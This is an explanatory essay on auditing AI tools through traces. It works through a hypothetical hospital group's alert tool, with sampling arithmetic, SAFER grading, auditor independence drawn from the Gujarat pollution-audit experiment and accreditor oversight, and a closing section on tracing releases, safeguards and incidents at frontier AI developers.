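| The help desk closed four tickets about missed alerts without telling the safety office | The help desk's sorting of tickets | All 150 tools in use |
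| One ward's readings stopped reaching the tool | An alarm for missing data | Every tool that uses the same connection |

These follow-up tests are much narrower than a trace. To test change approval, the auditor needs each tool's installed version and settings, the date they went live and the approval record. The auditor does not need to examine the night shift or the complaints.

The auditor also has to guess what the failing tools might have in common. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires auditors to investigate the cause of each failure under its sampling standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). If several failures share a feature, such as a location or period, auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend their tests to them.

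In the invented example, the auditor starts with the supplier, which provides 25 of the 120 registered tools, including the alert tool. The installation logs show that the other 24 were each updated at least once in the past year, so the control should have operated at least once for each. A computer draws ten of the 24, and the auditor finds unapproved changes in four. Two of these changes altered how a tool scores patients. The other two altered only a screen layout, which breaks the group's rule but is not a serious control failure.

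For three of the four tools, the supplier had emailed its update notices to a purchasing officer who left last year. For the fourth, a technician installed an urgent fix overnight and never asked for approval. The six tools with proper approvals each had an owner who received the notices directly.

The shared weakness therefore seems to be the abandoned mailbox more than the supplier. The purchasing officer may have dealt with other suppliers, so the auditor should next look for every contract that names that officer. The urgent fix looks more like an isolated mistake, unless technicians often install fixes this way.

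### What one failure can prove

If the group claims that it approves every change before it goes live, the alert tool alone disproves the claim. Clean traces can't prove it unless the auditor checks every change, since any unchecked change could be an exception.

But the group may claim only that change approval is reliable, which one failure doesn't disprove. Financial auditors test such claims by setting what the FRC calls a tolerable rate of deviation and checking whether the real failure rate is likely to exceed it. An AI auditor should choose the rate before testing, to avoid fitting it to the result.

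Suppose the auditor had decided to tolerate unapproved changes in 5% of the supplier's tools. Four of the ten sampled tools had them, which is far more than 5%, but the sample is small, so the auditor has to work out what it implies for all 24. If only 4 of the 24 had unapproved changes, a random draw of ten would include all four about 2% of the time. If 17 had them, the draw would include four or fewer of those 17 less than 1% of the time. At 95% confidence, between 5 and 16 of the tools have unapproved changes, or 21% to 67%, so even the low end of the range is well above 5%.

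The alert tool doesn't count towards this estimate, because its failure was the reason for testing the others. An auditor who included it and reported 5 out of 11 would overstate the rate.

The group could still argue that the alert tool is an exception, but anyone who calls a failure a one-off should have evidence from other tools. Financial auditors follow a similar principle. They may treat a failure in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after extra tests have given them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest. Their rule doesn't strictly apply to a tool that an auditor picked by judgement, but the principle is a good one to follow here too.

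A single observation can be enough to show that a problem is widespread. Joint Commission Resources' *The SAFER Matrix* (2020) gives the example of a nursing home that had put the alarm panel for its backup generator where nobody continually watched it. This counted as widespread because it could affect so many people in the building, whereas the failure of one of three call buttons in a surgical recovery area counted as limited. Similarly, if any technician in the hospital group can install any update without the system requiring approval, one demonstration would establish that the weakness affects every tool those technicians maintain.

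### Grading findings by harm and spread

These examples come from the Joint Commission's method for grading findings, the Survey Analysis for Evaluating Risk (SAFER). As *TJC Launches New SAFER Scoring Matrix* explains, the Joint Commission used to assign each requirement a risk category in advance. It stopped because the problems surveyors found under the same requirement varied so much in severity. Surveyors now place each finding on a three-by-three grid, according to how likely it is to cause harm and how widespread it is.

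Joint Commission International's brochure *Survey Analysis for Evaluating Risk (SAFER)* (2026) gives the definitions. Harm is low if it would be rare, moderate if it could happen occasionally, usually in combination with another failure, and high if the problem could directly cause it at any time. The spread is limited if the problem is an outlier that could affect very few people. It is a pattern if the problem recurs, or if it happened once but could affect more than a few people. It is widespread if the problem pervades the organisation, represents a systemic failure or could affect most people there. Immediate threats to life have a separate row above the grid.

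An auditor could grade some of the invented findings like this:

| Finding | Harm | Spread | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved threshold on the alert tool | Moderate | Pattern | Nurses may still notice that a patient is getting worse, but the setting affects many patients |
| Unapproved changes in four of ten other tools | Moderate | Pattern | The failure recurs, but the auditor has tested only one supplier's tools |
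| One warning that never reached a nurse | Moderate | Limited | The auditor knows of only one case |
| 30 tools missing from the register | Moderate | Widespread | A missing entry does harm only if the tool also fails, but the register omits a fifth of the tools in use |

A hospital must respond to every finding within 60 days, stating who will correct it, what they will do, when and how. For a moderate finding that forms a pattern, or anything worse, it must also explain how its leaders are involved and analyse how to prevent a recurrence. Surveyors may check these findings again on later visits.

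Grading involves judgement. The invented alert tool's failure to receive one ward's readings for 26 days could be graded as a limited problem because it affected a single location, or as a pattern because of the number of patients on the ward. To make grading less subjective, Joint Commission International's *Survey Analysis for Evaluating Risk (SAFER) Matrix FAQs* refers surveyed organisations to worked examples, called anchors. The Joint Commission also measures how much each surveyor's ratings vary compared with their peers'. An AI auditor should at least write down the reason for each grade, so that someone else can challenge it.

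The grid also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A surveyor who found mostly empty oxygen cylinders in racks labelled as full, in four out of four storage areas, graded the problem as widespread. That is reasonable, but forty out of forty would get the same grade on much stronger evidence, so the auditor should report confidence separately. Joint Commission International uses the grid to help hospitals decide what to fix first, not to decide whether to accredit them.

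### What the report must state

A reader who wasn't present needs enough information to judge how far a finding extends. GAO's *Report Content*, part of the US government's auditing standards, requires auditors to explain how the items they tested relate to the whole population, and whether the results can be projected to it. They must also report denials of access and excessive delays. For a trace, the report should cover at least the following:

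| What to state | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Population | 150 tools in use, of which 120 are registered; the test of change approval covered the supplier's 24 other registered tools |
| Who chose the cases, and how | The auditor chose the alert tool and the supplier by judgement; a computer drew the ten other tools |
| Records refused | The vendor declined to provide its test results for version 3.4; nobody refused access to the ten tools |
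| Versions examined | Version 3.4 of the alert tool, with a threshold of 0.70, on 3 March; an appendix lists the other ten versions, their settings and the dates |
| Confidence | High for the four unapproved changes, which the auditor saw on the live systems; much lower for the total among the 24 |
| What would make the finding out of date | A new version or setting, or a change in how the group approves updates |

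If financial auditors can't test a selected item in any suitable way, they must count it as a failure, which is stricter than recording it as untested. This removes the advantage of withholding a bad file, but it could make a hospital look worse than it is when a supplier is to blame for the refusal. An AI auditor can report both the result for the tools tested and what the result would be if every tool withheld from testing had failed.

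Caveats should appear next to the conclusion they affect. GAO requires this in addition to describing limitations in the methodology, which is sensible because a board may read only the summary. The evidence in the example supports this conclusion:

> Between 17 and 21 March, we compared the installed versions and settings of ten tools with the hospital group's approval records. We drew the ten at random from this supplier's 24 registered tools other than the alert tool. Four had unapproved changes. Change approval was not reliable for this supplier's tools, and we estimate that 5 to 16 of the 24 had unapproved changes (95% confidence). We did not test change approval for other suppliers' tools.

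It does not support this one:

> The hospital group has lost control of its AI. About 40% of its tools have unapproved changes, and patients are in danger.

The 40% comes from one supplier, which the auditor chose because one of its tools had already failed. The auditor can't apply it to the other 95 registered tools, let alone to the 30 that never went through the committee. The auditor tested only one control, so the result doesn't cover the group's others. And an unapproved change may be harmless, as the two new screen layouts probably were.

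### Is this just an anecdote?

A hospital executive could object that the auditor has generalised from an anecdote. The objection would be right if the auditor had examined only the alert tool before criticising change approval across the group. The story of the three patients whose warnings the higher threshold prevented is memorable, and a board might easily give it too much weight.

The ten further tests are a better basis for a general conclusion because the auditor defined the group of tools before a computer drew ten from it, and reported the six that passed along with the four that failed. The conclusion also covers only that group.

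The objection is stronger if the auditor tests many controls and reports only the worst. One or two out of twenty controls will probably look bad in a small sample even if the hospital is well run. The auditor should therefore list every control tested, including those that worked.

### When a finding goes out of date

The Joint Commission's *After the Survey* states that a hospital's accreditation is valid for about three years. That is far too long for a finding about one version of an AI tool. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, while slower-moving matters,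 such as governance, would be reviewed periodically.

They are writing about companies that build the most capable AI models, but the idea also applies to a hospital. If the auditor had found that version 3.4 worked well, that finding should lapse when the group installs version 3.5, changes the threshold or connects another hospital. The unfavourable finding that the wards were running an unapproved version on 3 March remains true after an update, though it may no longer describe the current system.

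Somebody also has to notice when a finding has lapsed. In this example, the group can't rely on its change records, because they missed version 3.4. It could instead have a computer check the installed versions every night and alert the auditor when one changes.

### Tracing the repair

After the audit, the hospital group will probably send the auditor a revised policy on updates. The auditor should read it but not take it as proof that staff have changed what they do. The inspector general of the US health department found nursing home inspectors making this mistake. State agencies have to verify that homes have corrected the problems found in inspections. HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) reports that seven of the nine agencies reviewed had not always done so. For 326 of the 700 problems sampled at those seven agencies (47%),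 the agency lacked adequate evidence that it had verified the correction.

For less serious problems, six of the seven agencies routinely accepted the home's correction plan as confirmation that the problems had been fixed, according to a summary by the law firm Hall Render. The homes may have fixed many of them, but the agencies couldn't show that they had.

Hospital accreditors rely partly on paperwork as well. Joint Commission International's *JCI Survey Analysis for Evaluating Risk (SAFER) Matrix* (2020) describes a process in which an accredited hospital sends in an improvement plan for its more serious findings, and the accreditor accepts or rejects it. The Joint Commission advises hospitals that rehearse their own tracers to repeat them periodically on the same subjects to make sure that improvements last, which is closer to a real check than reviewing a plan.

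The invented auditor should return once the group has installed a reasonable number of updates, perhaps after three months. The auditor uses the installed software and the supplier's release notes to list the changes since the repair, then draws ten at random and checks whether each was approved before installation. Drawing changes is better than drawing tools, because a tool with no recent updates would pass without any test of the new process. A clean result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because if one change in ten were still going live without approval, a sample of ten would miss them all about 35% of the time.

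The auditor can also ask a technician to try installing an unapproved update on a test copy and see whether anything stops the installation. The five tools with unapproved changes need their own checks, since a better process for future updates doesn't correct old ones. If the group reports that it has restored the alert tool's threshold to 0.60, the auditor should find recent patients in the log who scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and confirm that the tool sent a warning for each and that a nurse received it.

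## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The invented hospital group hired the auditor who found its unapproved threshold, and it will decide whether to hire the same auditor next year. An auditor who hopes to come back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody ever mentions it. The hospital group could influence the result in several ways, and each calls for a different safeguard:

- **Hiring and paying:** it picks an auditor known for mild reports, or makes part of the fee depend on the result.
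- **Advice:** it also buys consulting from the auditor, who then has more income to lose and may end up judging their own recommendations.
- **Access:** it shows the auditor the approval file but not the live settings.
- **Editing:** it asks the auditor to change "unapproved version" to "records not fully up to date".
- **Replacement:** it drops an auditor who reports something embarrassing and hires another.

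Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for instance, doesn't need fees from the agencies it examines, but it still needs them to give it access to their systems and files.

### Why a lenient trace is hard to spot

An auditor who traces an AI tool can be lenient without writing anything false. They could choose a tool with well-kept records, accept a manager's word about which version is running, stop before the night shift, or call a failure a one-off. By contrast, an auditor who understates a factory's smoke has to write down a false number, which someone else can expose by measuring again.

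Each of these choices could also be honest, since no auditor has time to follow everything. Two careful auditors might trace the same tool and stop in different places, so a missed fault is weak evidence of bias. The organization being audited can influence the choices without asking for anything improper. If its staff answer questions about one tool within an hour but take three weeks to answer questions about another, the auditor will probably learn more about the first.

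Random selection and a written plan leave less room for this. The plan might require the auditor to read the version from the live system and check at least 30 outputs before stopping. But someone has to judge whether the auditor followed the plan well, and that person shouldn't work for the auditee either.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, alongside the factory inspection experiment described earlier, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

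Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

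The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of each auditor's plant readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
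4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this would happen. The researchers could therefore compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

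| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without looking too good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

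Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at those that had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants also cut their pollution in response. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and they also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a plant's power cut off in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the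 limit.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. The fall also came from a regulator that was willing to punish, so a hospital board that receives an honest trace and does nothing about it is unlikely to see the same benefit.

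### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show which parts of the new system mattered, because every plant in that system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A fixed fee would not stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they still chose their own. And if nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and do no more work.

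Two patterns suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after engineers had checked one of their other clients. But the researchers didn't assign the checks or the bonus at random, so something else may have caused these patterns.

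A simple calculation shows why the parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who thinks only about money gains by hiding a failure when

d × V > q × r × S

Here d is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the future profit from that client, q is the chance that someone repeats the audit, r is the chance that the repeat reveals the hidden failure, and S is what the auditor loses if it does.

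Suppose the invented hospital group is worth $200,000 in future profit to its auditor, and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Honesty costs the auditor $60,000 on average. If a second team repeats 20% of audits and always finds what the first team hid, the penalty must exceed $300,000 to make hiding problems unprofitable. If the second team finds it only half the time, which seems plausible for a trace, the penalty must exceed $600,000. Few auditors of AI could pay that much, and losing future work might not be a large enough penalty either.

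Assigning auditors at random changes the other side of the formula. If the hospital group can't choose or dismiss the auditor, the auditor loses almost nothing by reporting honestly, so even a modest penalty is enough to deter a false report. The remaining danger is bribery, which repeat checks make riskier.

Gujarat's old rules also give reason not to rely on rotation. They limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, but this didn't prevent false reports, perhaps because other plants wanted to hire auditors who had been lenient.

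The system would be harder to copy for AI than for smoke. The engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment. A second team tracing an AI tool may arrive after an update, so it would need preserved logs and settings to repeat the first team's work. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments may need to last longer than a year where auditors take a long time to learn a client's business.

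### Factory auditors and who pays them

Research on private factory auditors suggests the same, on a much larger scale but with weaker methods. Many clothing and electronics brands require audits of working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when every member was a man.

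Nobody randomly assigned which auditor visited each factory or who paid for the audit. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run, and a returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory fixed them after the first visit. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but, unlike the Gujarat team, which had independent pollution readings, they had no independent measure of conditions in each factory.

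Training seems to help auditors notice more, but they may report less if they know the factory's managers. An organisation could therefore keep the same specialist firm for several years, so that the firm doesn't have to relearn the systems, but have different people do each trace.

### Who checks the hospital accreditors

The accreditors that made tracers standard practice face many of the same pressures. A US hospital chooses and pays its accreditor. In 2021 it could choose among four approved accreditors or ask a state agency for an inspection instead. The Joint Commission accredited more than 80% of the hospitals that used an accreditor to qualify for Medicare. The four accreditors surveyed hospitals almost 1,200 times that year and denied accreditation only 21 times.

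The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, used to test the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors didn't know what the accreditor had found. The latest results are in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), which appeared that September:

| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020, to 4 March |
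|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inspected again | 99 | 40 |
| Hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Hospitals where the accreditor had missed one | 42 | 18 |
| Share of all hospitals inspected again | 42% | 45% |
| Same share for the Joint Commission alone | 42% (37 of 88) | 38% (10 of 26) |

When state inspectors found serious problems at a hospital, the accreditor had nearly always missed at least one. In 2019, this happened at 42 of 48 such hospitals.

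The figures don't show that fees made the accreditors lenient. CMS assumes that any serious deficiency the state found was already there when the accreditor visited up to 60 days earlier, but some may have been new. The comparison also leaves out serious problems that accreditors found and the state missed. A fairer test would send two state teams to the same hospitals to learn how often they disagree. CMS cautions that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor performed badly.

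The Joint Commission's miss rate also varied with the kind of problem. In the 2020 sample, it missed serious faults in the physical environment, which includes fire safety, at 35% of hospitals, and other health and safety faults at 8%. In the previous year, it missed physical environment faults at 23% and the others at 31%. The 2020 figures fit the Canadian surveyors' complaint that tracers work poorly for checking the physical environment, but the previous year's figures make the method unlikely to be the whole explanation.

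CMS stopped the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so the newest figures are more than six years old. Instead, observers now watch the accreditor's surveyors at work and score them. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains that these observers are contractors who send their worksheets to CMS. Hospitals no longer have to go through two full surveys, and the observers can see why a surveyor missed something. But surveyors probably work harder when observed, just as hospital staff seem to be more careful when surveyors are present. Unannounced repeat checks, as in Gujarat, avoid this problem.

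### New limits on selling advice

Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they judge. The Joint Commission has long had an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, that offers consulting. Typical services include a mock survey, in which consultants imitate the accreditation survey and give the hospital a written list of faults to correct. This may well make the hospital safer, but the accreditor earns money by helping hospitals pass its own test.

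The Wall Street Journal raised the issue in 2017, and CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024. CMS published the final version, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), on 16 June 2026. Accreditors don't have to follow the regulations until they take effect on 16 June 2027.

CMS (2026) gives its reasons in a fact sheet. Accreditors often sold consulting just before a survey. Some told facilities the dates of visits that were supposed to be unannounced, and some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them over quality and safety. Some accreditors had told CMS that internal firewalls separated their consultants from their surveyors, but CMS doubted that these were enough. Even if a firewall stops surveyors from reading the consultants' files, the organisation still has an interest in keeping both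 kinds of income.

Under the final rule, an accreditor can't sell consulting to a facility before its first survey or in response to a complaint about it. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the ban also covers the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation period. CMS (2026) confirms in its press release that the ban includes mock surveys. An accreditor's owners, surveyors and other staff can't help survey a facility if they or their close relatives have ties to it. An accreditor that scores badly when observed must publish a plan to improve.

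This is an improvement, but for two years out of three an accreditor may still sell advice to the hospital it will later survey. CMS has limited one source of pressure and strengthened the checks on surveyors, but the hospital still chooses and pays its accreditor. In Gujarat, the researchers removed the auditee's choice of auditor.

Hospitals can still buy the same help at any time from consultants who don't accredit them. AI auditors could easily adopt this separation of advice from auditing. A firm that helps a hospital write its approval process shouldn't trace a tool that went through that process.

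### Online platforms and AI developers

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including how it assesses and reduces the risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

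The Act deals with several of these pressures. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and must not try to influence the auditor. The auditor must explain in the report anything it could not audit. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will respond to the recommendations. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators receive the full version.

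The company still picks the auditor and may keep the same one for up to ten years. The Act doesn't require a second auditor to repeat a random share of the work. Regulators can check the full report against their own investigations, but only when they have a reason to investigate. Gujarat's auditors still filed false reports, even though they faced a much shorter limit and could lose their certificates. Platform auditors may behave better because they tend to be large firms with reputations to protect, but their clients are also much larger.

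For companies that build the most capable AI models, outside assessments mostly rest on private contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that the public can rarely see the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose several safeguards:

- auditors must disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit
- all auditors work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for lenient ones
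- people wait for a period before moving between the industry and its auditors, in either direction
- auditors set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's preferred tests
- companies may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They are less specific about payment, calling for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and so might gain from a larger audit market. That is a reason to look for outside evidence on each proposal. The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to changing who pays auditors, although payment was only one of the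 changes made there. Nobody appears to have tested waiting periods in AI.

### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Quick to arrange; no new institution; the auditee may cooperate more | The auditor depends on the organisation being judged |
| A shared pool | Nobody can reward a mild report with more work; worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Someone has to collect the money and assign auditors; a badly matched auditor may miss technical faults |
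| An insurer | Pays for some failures, so wants to know about them | Cares mainly about harm it covers; may keep the results private |
| The government | Can demand access and publish failures | Limited staff and expertise; may be lenient toward its own agencies or favoured companies |

In most industries the auditee still pays the auditor because this is easy to arrange, and a few small changes make it safer. The auditee's board can hire the auditor, so that the managers who run the AI tools don't control the contract. The board can also pay a fixed fee before the work starts, for a fixed term that the auditee can't renew or cut short. Under a similar 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies, companies had to pay up front for ratings. Once the fee is paid, the auditee can't threaten to withhold it, but the auditor may still hope for future work.

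A pool has the best evidence behind it. Hospitals could pay into one according to their size, and a body that none of them controls could assign the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years and used research funding. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors. An AI pool would need auditors who understand very different systems, so it might have to draw at random from a short list of qualified firms.

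An insurer's interests only partly overlap with the public's. An insurer that would cover a lawsuit if the invented alert tool missed a patient has good reason to want version control. It has much less reason to care about a chatbot that wastes patients' time, or about harm that nobody can trace to the hospital. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that sends tough auditors could lose business to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks. An insurer that excludes those risks has no claims from them to prevent.

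Paying auditors with public money removes one source of bias but doesn't guarantee careful work. Government auditors have produced some of the most useful public findings on live systems, including that six Dutch algorithms failed. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing, and most US state agencies in a federal review couldn't show that they had always checked nursing homes' repairs.

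A reasonable first step for AI traces is to let the auditee keep paying the auditor but give it no control over which tool the auditor traces or what the report says. Another firm would repeat one trace in five, adding roughly 20% to the auditing work. If the repeats often find serious faults that the first auditor left out, the case for a pool becomes much stronger.

### The case for insiders and paid specialists

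Hospital executives could fairly object that outsiders make poor auditors. An employee knows that the purchasing officer left last year and nobody reads the mailbox. A firm that has installed a hundred alert tools knows which setting an update tends to overwrite. An independent auditor who has never seen the software may take two days to learn what an insider could explain in ten minutes, and still miss the fault.

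The objection is right that auditors need knowledge, because independence doesn't help if they can't read the log. The factory research found that better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations, and CMS agrees that consultants can help hospitals become safer.

An insider can supply knowledge without controlling the audit. A technician can show the auditor where the settings are, while a computer picks the tool to audit and the auditor reads the threshold. For the part of the sample that the auditor chooses by judgement, staff can suggest risky tools, preferably through a channel their managers can't see. A consultant who knows the product can join the team if they disclose past work for the vendor and don't write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit organisations bring in subcontractors or form consortia when they lack expertise.

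Internal audits are also worth doing because they are cheaper, so an organisation can run more of them, and because staff may admit more to a colleague than to an outsider. They suit a hospital that wants to find its own faults, but a patient or regulator deciding whether to trust the hospital needs an auditor whose job doesn't depend on the hospital.

### Checking a published audit

A reader usually can't repeat an audit, but can look for signs of who controlled it:

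| What to check | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired the auditor | The board or an outside body | The manager of the traced tool |
| All payments from the auditee, including for advice | Stated, with a fixed fee for the audit | Only the word "independent" |
| Who picked the case | The auditor or a random draw | The auditee, or no explanation |
| Why the auditor stopped | A rule written beforehand | The file was complete |
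| Who controlled the text | The auditor, with the auditee's reply printed separately | The auditee approved the final version |
| What happened to the last auditor | Served a fixed term | Left early after a critical report |
| Who checks the auditor | Someone repeats a random share of the work | Nobody, or a reviewer at the same firm |

A favourable result is weaker evidence when some of these answers are missing. A missing answer doesn't prove bias, since many honest auditors have never been asked to publish this information. The public account of the Hackensack Meridian review, for instance, gives too little information to fill in most of the table.

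With many reports from the same kind of audit, a reader can also look for suspicious patterns in the results. In Gujarat, the warning sign was a cluster of readings just under the limit. In the published audits of New York's hiring tools, nearly all of which cleared the 0.8 warning level, a reader could compare the number of ratios between 0.80 and 0.85 with the number between 0.75 and 0.80. A sharp drop below 0.8 might mean that auditors are nudging the numbers up, that employers are adjusting their tools until they just pass, or that employers with worse results aren't publishing. To find out which, somebody independent would have to recalculate a random sample of ratios from employers' own records, including those of employers that published nothing.

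## Tracing at companies that build general-purpose AI

The hypothetical hospital group's alert tool does one task, so an auditor can define a correct warning and count how often the tool gives one. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write software, answer medical questions and draft letters to landlords for millions of people on the same day, and its developer rarely learns how any of this turned out.

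At this scale, a sample of ordinary use can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation out of every million. An auditor who reads 10,000 conversations drawn at random has about a 99% chance of seeing none of these failures:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, an auditor would have to read about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day would still fail this way about 100 times a day. Auditors usually learn more about rare dangers by following the controls that should catch them than by following typical users.

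These models also change often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, while a formal internal audit often takes several weeks. Between releases, the developer may change the model's standing instructions, filters or tools. It may also send some users' requests to a different model, so two people using the same product at the same time may be using different systems.

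Developers also use their models in their own work, sometimes long before releasing them to the public. The version employees use may have wider permissions than the public one, and outsiders may not know it exists.

### A release, a safeguard, an internal deployment or an incident

"The model" is too broad a subject for a trace. An auditor could instead follow one release from its training data to its launch approval. Gomez and colleagues list evidence that an auditor could request at each stage of a model's life, and most of it fits this path:

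| Stage | Record to ask for | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of where the data came from and what the filters removed | Whether the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Training | History of changes to the code and settings | Whether anyone made a change without permission or a record |
| Safety tests | Full results, including successful attacks | Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities |
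| Repairs | Changes made after the tests | Whether they fixed the cause or only blocked the testers' exact wording |
| Launch approval | Committee minutes and the company's stated risk limits | Whether the launch broke a limit or left a safety objection unresolved |
| Live model | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released files | Whether the company released the model it had tested |

The last check can fail without any wrongdoing, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file and its fingerprint. The auditor should then ask whether anyone repeated the safety tests on the compressed version. Even a match doesn't prove that the whole system is the same, because the same model can run with different filters and tools.

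For the approval stage, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for a launch that the safety policy stopped or changed. If there isn't one, every model may have been comfortably within the limits, or the policy may have no real effect on launches. The auditor can ask the people who sign approvals which launch came closest to failing, and what they did about it.

The second option is to follow one promised safeguard from policy to live operation. Suppose a developer has promised that a filter will block requests for help with cyberattacks:

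| Stage | Record to ask for | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Published safety policy | Exactly what the company promised, and for which models |
| Design | Filter's specification and settings | Whether the design covers everything in the promise |
| Testing | Results of attempts to defeat the filter | Whether a sample of the tests gives the same result on the current version |
| Coverage | List of products and exempt customers | Whether the live traffic from each product passes through the filter |
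| Operation | Log of blocked requests | Whether agreed test requests from an ordinary account appear in it |
| Response | Records of flagged accounts | What staff did after each of several alerts, and how quickly |

The coverage stage is easy to overlook. If the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in tests, but 10% of real harmful requests arrive through products that don't use it, it blocks only about 89% of the total (0.9 × 99%). The real figure could be lower, because people who want forbidden help will look for the unfiltered products.

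An auditor tracing an internal deployment, such as an agent that writes the company's code, would find out who authorised it, what it may change, who monitors it and what has gone wrong. Much of this resembles the check of the hospital's booking agent, but the internal agent may be a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

The fourth option is to trace an incident from the first sign of trouble to the repair. At a developer, the cause may lie in the model's training. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to search training data automatically for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Few deployers could arrange such a search or removal.

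### When one part misleads about the whole

Brundage and colleagues would object to judging a developer by any of these. They warn of an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this happens, and a trace helps with some more than others:

| Error | How it happens | Does a trace help? |
|---|---|---|
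| Portfolio blindness | The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier version runs elsewhere | Only if the auditor picks the riskier version |
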